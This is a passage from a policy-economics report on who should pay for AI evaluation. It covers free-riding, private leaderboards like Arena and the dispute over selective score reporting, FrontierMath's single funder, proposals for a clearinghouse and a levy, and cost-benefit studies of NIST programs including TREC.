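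Restaurant grades are the most encouraging of these examples, but Erlei and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from products that are fairly simple to regulate. An inspector can spot a dirty kitchen more easily than a flaw in X-ray software.

### Lane's method for assessing standards

In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026), a report for NIST, Julia Lane finds that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. In an earlier draft, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2024), Lane quotes NIST's observation that most standards bodies don't track the impact of a standard after they finish it.

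Lane proposes starting with a "theory of change", an account of how work on a standard is supposed to produce benefits. For a standard on testing X-ray software, it might look like this:

- *Inputs*: experts' time and existing research on testing.
- *Activities*: drafting, comments and votes.
- *Outputs*: the published standard.
- *Outcomes*: companies adopt it and report comparable error rates.
- *Goals*: hospitals make better purchases, companies improve their products, and trust becomes better justified.

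Counting meetings and published pages covers only the first three. Lane told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, that asking for standards will produce plenty of them, but people won't necessarily adopt them. Evaluators can look for signs of adoption in downloads, citations and surveys, though a download doesn't prove that anyone followed the standard.

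To measure the effect of adoption, evaluators need to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose companies that adopt the X-ray standard reduce their programs' average miss rate from 8% to 5% in a year, while other companies reduce theirs from 10% to 8%. Subtracting the other companies' two-point improvement from the adopters' three-point improvement gives an estimated effect of one percentage point. Looking only at the adopters' improvement, or only at the final gap between the groups, would give an estimate of three points.

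Even that may be too much because, as with NIST's risk framework, the most careful companies may be the first to adopt. Lane's draft gives the example of LEED, a standard for environmentally friendly buildings, whose early adopters were probably different from the start. If the best X-ray companies both adopt early and improve faster, subtracting the other companies' progress doesn't isolate the effect of adoption. Random selection would again make the comparison fairer. For example, NIST could offer help with adoption to 100 applicants chosen at random from 200.

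Lane identifies several other threats to validity. A product may follow many standards, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one. A measure of errors may not capture the harm that matters in a particular industry, and a standard that works in one setting may fail in another. Lane also points to timing, because agricultural research most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, far longer than most AI products stay on the market.

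A full evaluation can be expensive, but it needn't cost much compared with the program it covers. Lane cites a proposal to spend $5 million a year evaluating a national AI research resource, about 1% of the resource's proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

The method is sensible, but Lane acknowledges that it has not yet been applied to any kind of standard. One passage also states that standards developed with their users "inevitably" increase innovation and trust, which is what an evaluation is supposed to test.

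### AI has spread without agreed tests

AI adoption does not generally require agreed measurement. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots before there was an agreed way to test them, and Lane accepts that AI standards often arrive after the products they cover. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) supports independent certification but concedes that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. It argues that a certificate has little commercial effect unless purchasers, investors or regulators take it into account.

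The lemons argument is more convincing for some AI products than for others. People can try a chatbot for free, notice some of its mistakes and switch to another, but a hospital may sign a contract to use a diagnostic program for several years and never learn which cases of pneumonia it missed. Independent tests are most useful when buyers can't judge a product's quality even after using it, and when mistakes have serious consequences.

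Buyers can adopt AI programs quickly and still choose badly. In the earlier example of 400 hospitals, the shared test reduced the expected cost of bad choices by $16 million without changing how many hospitals bought a program.

Better choices are therefore the safest benefit to include in a case for public funding. Erlei's experiment provides direct evidence for them, and the restaurant studies show a similar effect in a real market. The evidence for wider adoption is mostly stated intentions, and the effect on AI innovation is still an assumption. Even if adoption does widen, the gain is smaller than the value of the extra sales. If a test persuades ten more hospitals to buy the good X-ray program, they get $1 million of value a year, but the programs cost $800,000 to supply, so the gain is $200,000 before subtracting the cost of the test.

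## Who would supply shared AI measurement without government

A shared test may never get built, even if it is worth far more than it costs, because everyone who would benefit hopes somebody else will pay for it. Economists call this free-riding, and it is the main reason to doubt that markets would supply enough shared AI measurement. Still, markets already supply a good deal of it, and some of the companies involved make a lot of money.

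### Why firms wait for one another

Suppose a test of programming assistants costs $5 million and would be worth $2 million to each of ten software firms. The total benefit is $20 million, but a firm that paid for the test alone would lose $3 million. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $500,000 and gain $1.5 million overall. A firm that refused to join would gain even more, because the other nine would still find the test worth paying for and the tenth could use it for free.

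The firms might reach a deal anyway. Three of them could pay $1.67 million each and still gain a little. If any of the three dropped out, the deal would fail, because the other two would have to pay $2.5 million each, more than the test is worth to them. But every firm would rather be one of the seven that pay nothing, so the models they want to test could be replaced before they agree.

Hospitals would find it much harder to reach a deal. In the earlier example, a $3 million test saved each of 400 hospitals $25,000, so at least 120 would have to sign up to cover its cost. *Economic Impact of the National Measurement System* (Lambert 2010), a British government paper, summarizes a study by the economist Peter Swann that makes the same point about physical measurement. Companies can sometimes form a club to share the cost of a project, but the beneficiaries are often too scattered and varied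 to do so.

Firms can also spend too much. If the programming test were worth $6 million to each firm, all ten would be willing to pay for their own, spending $50 million in total instead of $5 million and producing ten sets of scores that nobody can compare. Lambert describes a real case among North Sea oil producers, who share a pipeline and split its output according to how much oil each measures going in. Their instruments were found to over-measure hot oil and under-measure cold oil, so a public laboratory worked out a better calibration for about £200,000. Lambert estimates that the companies would otherwise have spent £500,000 on private projects and another £500,000 on legal disputes.

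In a review for NIST, *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*, Link and Scott (2012) argue that shared technical tools have economic value only if people use them uniformly and widely. This claim is too strong for AI tests, since a company can improve its product with a test nobody else uses. It holds better for buyers, who need to compare products.

Link and Scott call these tools "quasi-public" because they are partly private goods. A firm that pays for a test gets some of the benefit itself, so industry should pay for some testing, though less than the total benefit would justify. Swann expects the shortfall to be largest for research on measurement methods, which costs a lot to do and little to share. It should be smaller for building measurement tools and slight for everyday measurement. For example, a hospital that checks its X-ray program every month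 benefits most from the check and can pay for it.

Private payers may also choose the wrong test. Swann warns that a supplier has little reason to offer a measurement on which its own product does badly. A company whose X-ray program often misses pneumonia in children would be unlikely to sponsor a test on children's scans.

### What private suppliers already sell

The best-known private supplier of AI tests is Arena, a company that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking. It gives the ranking away and gets around free-riding by selling a detailed analysis of how a company's models do with Arena's users, which it can withhold from people who don't pay.

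AI evaluation has become a big business. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales scaled up to a year) rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. The June figure is ten times what NIST's AI centre was allocated for a year. Customers pay for what they use, so the revenue could also fall quickly. HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

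Other private suppliers differ greatly in size and in who pays them. The estimates for Mercor and Design Arena come from two pieces by the research firm Sacra, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* and a profile of Design Arena. The figure for AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI, comes from The Decoder.

| Supplier | Main payers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor (human experts who help train models) | AI developers | $2 billion annualized revenue, June 2026 |
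| Arena (rankings by users' votes) | AI developers and other companies | $100 million annualized revenue, June 2026 |
| Design Arena (similar rankings for design work) | AI developers | $60 million annualized revenue, July 2026 |
| AVERI | Donors, including employees of AI companies | $7.5 million raised |

Most of Mercor's revenue pays for training models, so it should not count as spending on shared measurement. Even the leaderboards earn most of their money from private analysis. Private suppliers can also shut down. Yupp, a rival to Arena, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million.

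Industry consortia come closest to Swann's clubs. MLCommons, whose members include chip makers, cloud companies and universities, runs the MLPerf tests, which measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Members pay dues, and companies that submit results review one another's. Rivals can agree on such a test fairly easily because speed has a unit. A few large companies also get enough of the benefit to pay for it.

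Several non-profits measure AI too. Epoch AI builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, and METR tests what advanced AI agents can do. METR does not take money from leading AI developers, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but some White House officials and AI executives still consider such groups too close to the companies. The field is small, and people move between the developers and the groups that evaluate them.

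Consulting and audit firms work for individual clients. Eric Syphard, head of AI at one such firm, Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view". They leave out, for instance, how often a model writes code with security flaws or how much its responses vary with the prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it benefits when people are dissatisfied with existing ones, but a business buying a programming assistant would want this information.

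Demand for auditors is growing. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors have also asked for rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), the head of another assurance firm asks who audits the AI auditors. Both firms could gain from rules that raise their competitors' costs. They are probably right anyway, because good auditors, like good X-ray companies, leave a market in which buyers can't recognize them.

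### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, of favouring large companies. They studied two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and found that a few developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

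Singh and colleagues also found that some companies got far more data from Arena's users than others. Google and OpenAI each received around 20% of it, while 83 models that anyone can download together received about 30%. In an experiment, when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's organizers had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters but officially listed only 47 as retired.

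LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as it had capacity for. It also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI grader, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain on the live leaderboard. That objection is fair, but the experiment still gives developers a reason to want the data.

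The most important disagreement is over how much private testing helps. LMArena calculated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It dismissed a claim of more than 100 points, saying the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. On Arena's scale, which resembles the one CAISI used for DeepSeek, a model with an 11-point lead would be expected to win about 52% of votes against the lower-scored model, and one with a 100-point lead would be expected to win 64%.

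The boost depends on how many votes each version has received. One of LMArena's examples is a score of 1069 ± 27. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions with that much uncertainty, the best would typically score about 28 points too high by luck, a lead that would normally mean winning 54% of votes. More votes would shrink the error, as LMArena argues, but the score matters most to a developer on launch day, when the fewest fresh votes have come in.

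LMArena promised to mark some scores as "provisional" until they had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues went further, proposing a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Publishing every score would be the better remedy, because readers could see how many attempts a developer had needed. More votes also can't fix a difference between the tested version and the product on sale, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the two matched.

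Both sides had something to gain. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their complaints in late 2024 probably helped persuade the organizers to publish more about their policy. Competitors can therefore check a private tester to some extent, if they can get the data.

Arena's potential conflict of interest has grown since the study, because it began selling evaluations a few months later. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew of The Information, and Arena ranks these companies' models. Its chief executive still describes the platform as "free and independent" (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). Nothing in the dispute shows that a company can buy a higher rank, but Arena would have a lot to lose if a major customer left over a low rank.

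### FrontierMath's single funder

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, the model scored just over 25% on these problems, while other companies' models scored under 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that Epoch had not disclosed this until the day of the demonstration. Even some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

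Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch apologized for the secrecy about OpenAI's involvement in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch's contract had limited what it could disclose. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

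This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The 50 questions it couldn't see were a real but limited safeguard. A score of 25% on them would have a 95% margin of error of ±12 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from a score of 2% but too large to show whether seeing the other 250 questions had raised it by ten points. Newer models have made the original result obsolete, scoring up to 94% by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd.

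The case shows a less obvious problem with free-riding, which is that a company that pays for a shared test by itself has reason to ask for something its rivals won't get. Good test problems are expensive, and Epoch had approached several possible funders before it made the deal with OpenAI. OpenAI got ownership and most of the answers. Ten companies paying equal shares would have found it harder to agree to give the answers to only one of them.

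### Ways to share the bill

Public funding doesn't require public operation. Taxpayers can pay a university to build a test, and companies can pay a government laboratory to run one, as they do when NIST calibrates their instruments. Link and Scott keep the two questions apart when they assess past programs. For work that a government laboratory does itself, they ask whether private firms could have done it more efficiently. For private work with public money, they ask how much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm. The main arrangements for AI divide up the paying and the testing differently:

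| Arrangement | Who pays | Who does the testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fees | Each customer | NIST or a private firm | Leaves out research that helps everyone |
| Compulsory levy | Every company in the industry | Either | Some companies pay more than they gain |
| Government grant | Taxpayers | A university, non-profit or company | Government has to judge the quality |
| Joint research | NIST and a company | Both | The company may sell to developers it tests |
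| NIST foundation | Mostly donors | NIST and its partners | Donors may want favours |
| Clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Accredited auditors | Companies can stay out |

A levy stops free-riding. In the example of the ten software firms, a levy of $500,000 each would pay for the test and leave every firm $1.5 million better off. But if the test were worth only $300,000 to one of them, that firm would lose $200,000. Basing the levy on sales would help if bigger firms gain more from the test. American companies with publicly traded shares already pay a similar compulsory fee for the board that oversees their auditors. NTIA, another agency in the Commerce Department, has collected suggestions for such boards in AI.

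DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test, is an example of joint research with NIST's AI centre. Their cooperative research agreement let the government contribute staff and expertise but not pay Scale. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. They announced the partnership in February 2025 and released DualChem 20 months later. This saves public money, but Scale also sells data and tests to AI developers, and Meta, which makes its own models, invested in Scale in 2025. NIST should at least disclose such ties next to the scores.

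The think tank IFP proposes a foundation that would raise private money for NIST's work, as existing foundations do for other agencies. It could pay fellows more than the government can, organize prizes, and help small companies take part in writing standards. By one estimate IFP cites, a firm spends about $300,000 a year to have one engineer participate fully, so a foundation could support ten small companies for $3 million a year. NIST could hardly fund companies itself without appearing to favour some of them.

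IFP reports that existing foundations raise an average of $67 for every federal dollar. That figure measures fundraising, not benefits, and some donors might have funded similar work anyway. A foundation also depends on voluntary gifts, so it doesn't solve free-riding. IFP stresses that a foundation shouldn't replace government funding and would need safeguards against conflicts of interest involving donors. Those safeguards matter especially if AI developers are paying for tests of their own products.

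The most ambitious of these proposals is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026). It calls for Congress to create a federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to companies. The proposal is mainly about safety, but the same system could check ordinary claims about accuracy.

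Neutral assignment is the best part of the plan, because an auditor that doesn't depend on the company for its next contract has less reason to be lenient. Good evidence for this comes from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Some plants kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew their readings might be rechecked. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from assignment alone.

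The opt-in fee is weaker. If the clearinghouse cost $20 million a year and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million. If four left, the others would each pay about $3.3 million, which might persuade more to leave. Companies would be more likely to stay if membership gave them something valuable. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* suggests legal clarity as a reward in a related scheme, where the government sets standards and licensed private verifiers compete to check that companies meet them. Competition would keep prices down, but if companies can choose their verifier, lenient verifiers may attract the most business. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

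Money could also come from a pooled industry fund. A plan published in Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run the fund, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool resources. Such a fund would have prevented the FrontierMath problem, because no single company would have negotiated the terms. As with the clearinghouse, companies would still need a reason to contribute.

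### What markets leave out

AI developers pay generously for tests that help them improve their own models. Markets also supply rankings of popular chatbots, such as Arena, and more disclosure could mostly fix the rankings' faults. A public copy of Arena would therefore add little and probably fail the test for public funding. Companies can also pay for their own certification, as long as someone else accredits the auditors and, ideally, assigns them.

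The case for public funding is much stronger for research on methods. Any evaluator can use Miller's formula for comparing two models without paying for it, so a company that funded such work would get only a small part of the benefit. AI developers publish some of this research, but they have less reason to study problems that mainly affect buyers.

Checking whether test scores predict real results also needs a neutral funder. A company whose X-ray program tops the ranking has no reason to finance a study that might discredit the test, and its rivals would want the study to discredit it. Tests for buyers with little money, such as rural clinics or speakers of a small language, need a neutral funder too.

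Government can pay for most of this without running it. A university could build the X-ray test under a grant that requires it to publish its methods, keep the scans secret, and take no money from the sellers. NIST is the better operator when federal agencies already hold the data, as with the border photographs in its face recognition tests, or when every capable private tester sells to the companies it would test. NIST has no product to sell, but it answers to the White House, which has already told it what to remove from the AI RMF. For a politically sensitive test, such as one for bias in hiring software, an outside operator with several years of guaranteed funding might be more independent.

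## What earlier measurement programs were worth

A public AI test has to be worth more than it costs, whoever runs it. Nobody appears to have put a dollar value on NIST's newest AI tests, but economists have valued many of its older measurement programs. NIST has run these valuation studies regularly since 1992, and Tassey (2003), in *Methods for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Government R&D*, counted 30 that looked back at its laboratory research. The closest precedent for AI is a 2010 study of TREC, a series of tests for search engines.

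### Three measures of value

Economists discount later benefits and costs, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. NIST's studies use a rate of 7% a year after inflation, which the White House budget office chose as an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private investment.

Suppose a public test costs $1 million today and saves its users $600,000 at the end of each of the next two years. The discounted benefits are

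$600,000/1.07 + $600,000/1.07² ≈ $1,085,000.

Economists summarize a result like this in three ways:

- The *benefit-cost ratio* is the discounted benefits divided by the discounted costs, here 1.08.
- The *net present value* is the discounted benefits minus the discounted costs, here $85,000.
- The *internal rate of return* is the discount rate that would make the net present value zero, here about 13%. The test is worthwhile because 13% is more than 7%.

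The three can rank programs differently, as they do in NIST's results for three programs that economists studied in 2002:

| Program | Benefit-cost ratio | Rate of return | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling who can use which computer files | 109 | 44% | $292 million |
| Reference gases for checking emissions | 21 | 221% | $49 million |
| Exchanging design data between manufacturers | 8 | 32% | $180 million |

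The reference gases had by far the highest rate of return and the lowest net present value. A high rate of return usually means the benefits came quickly, while a high net present value means they were large. The budget office treats net present value as the standard criterion, and of the three measures it comes closest to showing whether a program's added benefits exceed its cost. The benefit-cost ratio is more useful to an agency that has a fixed budget and more good projects than it can pay for.

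### Was public provision cheaper?

All three measures depend on what the economist compares the program with. In 1958 Zvi Griliches valued public research on hybrid corn by comparing the new seed with the old technology. This became the traditional method, which counts everything producers and consumers gain from an innovation as a benefit of the research behind it.

Link and Scott object that large seed companies might have developed hybrid corn themselves if the government hadn't. In that case, the public program deserves credit only for sparing them the expense. With their counterfactual method, Link and Scott estimate what private firms would have spent to replace the public work, and add the value users would have lost if the replacement had been worse. If the total exceeds the public program's cost, the government was the cheaper supplier.

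Suppose a public test costs $3 million and is worth $10 million to hospitals. Without it, a hospital association would have spent $5 million on a cruder test worth $8 million. The traditional method gives a benefit-cost ratio of 10/3, or 3.3. Under the counterfactual method, the benefits are the $5 million the association saved plus the $2 million of extra value, so the ratio is 7/3, or 2.3. If the association could instead have built an equally good test for $2 million, the traditional ratio would still be 3.3, but the counterfactual ratio would fall to 0.67, and the government should have left the job to the association.

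This is the same comparison as *B* − *S* > *C*. In the first case, hospitals would have been $3 million better off with the association's test (8 − 5), so the public test adds $7 million to what they would have had anyway.

The British laboratory's work for the North Sea oil producers cost about £200,000 and saved the companies an estimated £1 million, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 5 by this method.

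An avoided cost is a benefit only if somebody would have paid it. A firm may tell an interviewer that replacing a test would have cost it $5 million. But if the test was worth only $1 million to the firm, it would have gone without the test, and the benefit is $1 million. Economists can reduce this problem by also asking firms what they would have done, but the answers are still hypothetical.

These studies also tend to get few answers. One study, of NIST's work on radioactive drugs, found a benefit-to-cost ratio of 97 from interviews with seven manufacturers, the only American ones in the program, so a bigger sample wasn't available. But Link and Scott reviewed 17 of NIST's studies and found that none gave a formal confidence interval, an omission that NIST would criticize in an AI benchmark.

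### The record

Studies of earlier measurement programs report large returns. NIST's summary of 16 studies from 2000 to 2011 gives an average benefit-cost ratio of 47. *The economics of metrology* (Robertson and Swanepoel, 2015), a research paper for the Australian government, reports the same average for American studies, with ratios ranging from 4 for building technology to 249 for computer security. Link's 1995 study of the calibration service behind household electricity meters found a ratio of 41.

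The studies that Link and Scott reviewed show how much the coverage varied:

| NIST program | Ratio | What the study left out |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating thermocouples, a kind of temperature sensor | 3 | Gains to people who use the sensors |
| Data on new refrigerants | 4 | Most of the value of better products |
| Filling tiny copper wires in computer chips | 6 | Everything except cheaper research |
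| Measuring insulating materials in chips | 9 | Everything except cheaper research |
| Reference fuels with known sulfur content | 113 | Gains in research |
| The Data Encryption Standard | 145 | Gains in research, because the survey failed |

The two semiconductor projects have low ratios, but their studies left out any benefits from making better chips or making them more cheaply. We can't tell from the table whether the fuel samples were a better investment. For this reason, Link and Scott warn readers not to compare the ratios.

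The estimated ratio of benefits to costs for a single program can vary greatly with how much of the economy the study covers. NIST published a study of the Advanced Encryption Standard, a method of scrambling data that protects bank transactions and online shopping. Its most conservative estimate was 29 to 1, and its estimate for the whole economy was 1,976 to 1.

An average of these ratios means little. The 17 studies contain 20 ratios, because one study covered four projects. The median ratio is about 16, but the mean is 324, and it drops to 57 without one project on bone grafts that had a ratio of 5,400. Averaging also gives a small project as much weight as a large one. If a $1 million project has a ratio of 90 and a $100 million project has a ratio of 4, their average ratio is 47, but together they return only $4.85 for each dollar spent.

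Another problem is that NIST chose programs for study because it thought they had affected industry. Suppose it ran ten projects of equal cost, and one returned 47 times its cost while the other nine returned nothing. Studying only the successful one would give a ratio of 47, but the ratio for all ten would be 4.7. The ten would still be a good investment, but a government considering a new project doesn't know whether it will succeed.

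The ratios are too low for the programs studied because they leave out some benefits. They are also too high as a guide to the next program, because the programs chosen for study were successful ones. Nobody knows how much these two errors offset each other. The record is good evidence that public measurement has sometimes returned many times what it cost, but it doesn't justify estimating the benefits of AI measurement by multiplying its budget by 47.

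### Evidence from whole economies

Another approach avoids choosing successful projects by using statistics for a whole country. Robertson and Swanepoel collect international studies of what happens when a country's stock of documentary standards grows by 1%. The studies associate that growth with increases of:

- 0.1% to 0.17% in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital;
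- 0.05% to 0.36% in labour productivity;
- 0.17% to 1% in gross domestic product.

The top of the last range is hard to believe as a measure of cause and effect. In a country with 20,000 standards and an annual output of $1 trillion, it would mean that 200 more standards raised output by $10 billion, or $50 million each. A more likely explanation is that growing economies write more standards because new industries need them. Counting standards also gives a standard for the width of office folders the same weight as one for electrical safety.

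Economists can instead compare firms. Link and Scott describe a study by Busom of 154 Spanish firms, about 45% of which received public support for research. Busom found that the support increased firms' own spending on research, after allowing for other differences between the firms. A similar study could compare firms that pay a public laboratory for calibration with comparable firms that don't.

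It is much harder to value a free public test by comparing users with non-users, because both may gain from it. A hospital that never looks at NIST's results may still get better software because the seller improved it in response to them. The comparison would then understate the test's value. Link and Scott make the same point about any program whose main benefits spread beyond the firms taking part.

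### A common test for search engines

In 1990 a researcher with a better way to search documents could not convincingly prove it was better. The largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, while commercial services searched far more, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). In the late 1980s Gerard Salton, a pioneer of statistical search methods, tried to persuade DIALOG, a large search company, to adopt some of these methods, but DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had tested them on a large collection.

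The shortage was already known in 1975, when two British researchers, Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen, proposed a much bigger shared collection, but nobody funded it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later needed a way to evaluate its own search program, so it paid Donna Harman of NIST to build a collection of about 750,000 documents, including newspaper articles and government papers. Harman then suggested releasing the collection to everyone and holding a workshop to compare search systems. The first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) took place in 1992 with 25 organizations.

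A TREC test collection consists of documents, queries, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. With these, a researcher can calculate a system's precision, the share of the documents it returns that are relevant, and its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it returns. If 100 documents are relevant to a query and a system returns 80 documents, of which 60 are relevant, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Returning more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision.

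Recall is hard to measure in a big collection because somebody has to know which relevant documents a system missed. At 30 seconds each, reading 750,000 documents would take a person 6,250 hours for a single query. TREC used a shortcut called pooling, which Sparck Jones had worked out for the 1975 proposal. Each competing system submits a ranked list, and the assessors read only the top 100 documents from each. With 25 systems, that is at most 2,500 documents, or about 21 hours of reading. But the assessors never read a relevant document that no system ranked highly, so a later system that finds it may get no credit.

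Each year of the competition, NIST released the documents around March and the queries in late spring. Participants ran their own systems and usually had six to eight weeks to send in the results, which left little time to adjust a system to the queries. Assessors, often retired intelligence analysts, judged the documents over the summer, and everyone met in November to discuss what had worked. A few months later NIST made the queries and judgments available to people who hadn't taken part.

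TREC therefore kept its material secret only temporarily, while NIST keeps the photographs in its face recognition tests hidden. Old collections became shared research tools, and NIST renewed the competition with new queries and subjects. It added tests on spoken recordings, video, genetics and legal documents, among others. Participation peaked at 117 organizations in 2005. By 2016 more than 300 had taken part at some point, according to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*.

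Search systems improved quickly in TREC's early years. Each year, Buckley, Singhal and Mitra tested the latest version of SMART, a search system Salton had started, on the 1992 collection. Its results improved by an average of 20% to 25% a year. This shows progress on a fixed task, but not how much of it would have happened without TREC.

TREC also influenced at least one early web search company. Hal Varian, later Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that around 1994 Eric Brewer of Berkeley had asked for help finding experts on search. His request led to a formula that William Cooper, a retired Berkeley researcher, had published at TREC. Brewer used it as the basis of the Inktomi search engine.

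### What researchers thought TREC was worth

NIST commissioned Rowe and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RTI International, to estimate TREC's value from 1991 to 2009. They compared the world with TREC to one with neither TREC nor a similar program. They first planned to ask researchers how much time and money TREC had saved them. That didn't work because many couldn't say what they would have done without it. Some would have studied something else, and a few thought their companies might not have existed.

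The survey therefore asked directly how much value TREC had contributed to the respondent's organization. Economists call this contingent valuation and often use it for things without a market price, such as clean air. Each respondent got a suggested amount and answered yes or no to whether TREC had been worth at least that much. A yes led to a higher amount and a no to a lower one. The amount was

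(*M* + *N* × *R* × *V* × *P*) × *X*,

where *M* is a yearly membership fee for a data-sharing organization ($200,000 for companies), *N* is the number of search researchers, *R* is the share of them whose work the respondent knew about, *V* is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000), and *X* is the number of years the organization had used TREC. *P* began at 50% and could go as high as 1,000% or as low as zero.

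A respondent who knew all ten of their company's search researchers, and whose company had used TREC for ten years, would first be asked whether TREC had contributed at least $9.3 million. Few people know such a figure offhand, and the opening amount may influence the answer. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this "starting point bias". They chose the method because they didn't expect enough responses for a better one, which would show each person a single amount and infer the average value from the answers.

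The survey received 404 responses, 93 from people who worked for American organizations and 153 from people at foreign ones. The rest didn't identify an employer. The valuation used only the 93 American responses. Of those respondents, 61 worked at universities or academic laboratories and 28 at companies. The companies accounted for an estimated 58% of American firms' spending on search research in 2008.

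| In 2009 dollars | Reported by respondents | Extended to other organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Costs | $30 million | $30 million |
| Discounted benefits | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Discounted costs | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 3.35 | 5.07 |
| Net present value | $37.4 million | $64.7 million |

The costs include about $29 million to run TREC and $1 million for Americans to attend the workshops. NIST paid $11.2 million of the total, and DARPA and other agencies, including the National Security Agency, paid most of the rest. One passage in the study gives the cost of running TREC as $41.7 million, but the study's breakdown adds up to $29 million.

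The lower ratio is safer because it includes no gains for American organizations that didn't respond. The higher ratio is based on the assumption that those organizations gained as much per dollar of research spending as the ones that responded. They probably gained less, since Rowe and colleagues recruited people through the mailing lists of TREC and a society for search researchers, and people who valued TREC were more likely to reply.

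A few companies also account for most of the benefits. Companies reported $90 million of the $105 million. Valuations from 13 respondents at American search and software companies ranged from $0.1 million to $27.6 million, and the largest is about a quarter of the reported total. Without it, the benefits would still be roughly 2.6 times the costs before discounting. The program would have paid for itself even if respondents had overstated TREC's value threefold.

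The bigger doubt is what companies would have done without TREC. In follow-up interviews, company respondents typically said they had added up the cost of reaching the same quality on the same schedule, and many said they would have spent whatever that took. But summing their answers assumes that every company would have built its own collection, when one would have served them all. The companies might have shared the cost, in which case TREC saved them much less. Some might also have done without a collection, as most of the industry did before 1992.

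University researchers mostly couldn't have paid for a replacement, so they instead estimated how much time they would have wasted on poor data and on methods others had already found ineffective. This counterfactual is more believable, but their estimates make up only about a seventh of the reported benefits.

The ratios also exclude gains to foreign organizations, to students who learned their trade at TREC, and to everyone who uses a search engine, and these omissions make them too low. Organizations in the survey also said what they would pay for another year of similar services. Their answers totaled $5.2 million, or $7 million when extended to other organizations, against a yearly cost of about $1.7 million. These figures are more relevant to a decision about next year's budget than the total since 1991.

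### Billions of hours of searching

Rowe and colleagues also made a much more speculative estimate, which they left out of both ratios. They asked search researchers how much faster people could find things with a 2009 search engine than with a 1999 one, using the same computer and the same web. The average answer was 215% faster, which they treated as cutting search time roughly in half. On average, respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement.

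Americans spent about 8.6 billion hours using search engines from 1999 to 2009. If the engines had not improved, the same searches would have taken an estimated 9.9 billion hours more. Crediting TREC with 32% of that saving gives the figure of up to 3.15 billion hours.

At $10 an hour, those hours would be worth $31.5 billion, about 300 times the benefits that organizations reported for themselves. Even if TREC deserved credit for only 1% of the improvement, the time would be worth almost $1 billion. A guess about TREC's share of the credit could therefore outweigh everything else in the study. Rowe and colleagues had good reasons to keep the value of this time separate, since they considered both percentages highly subjective and people with slower search engines might have searched less.

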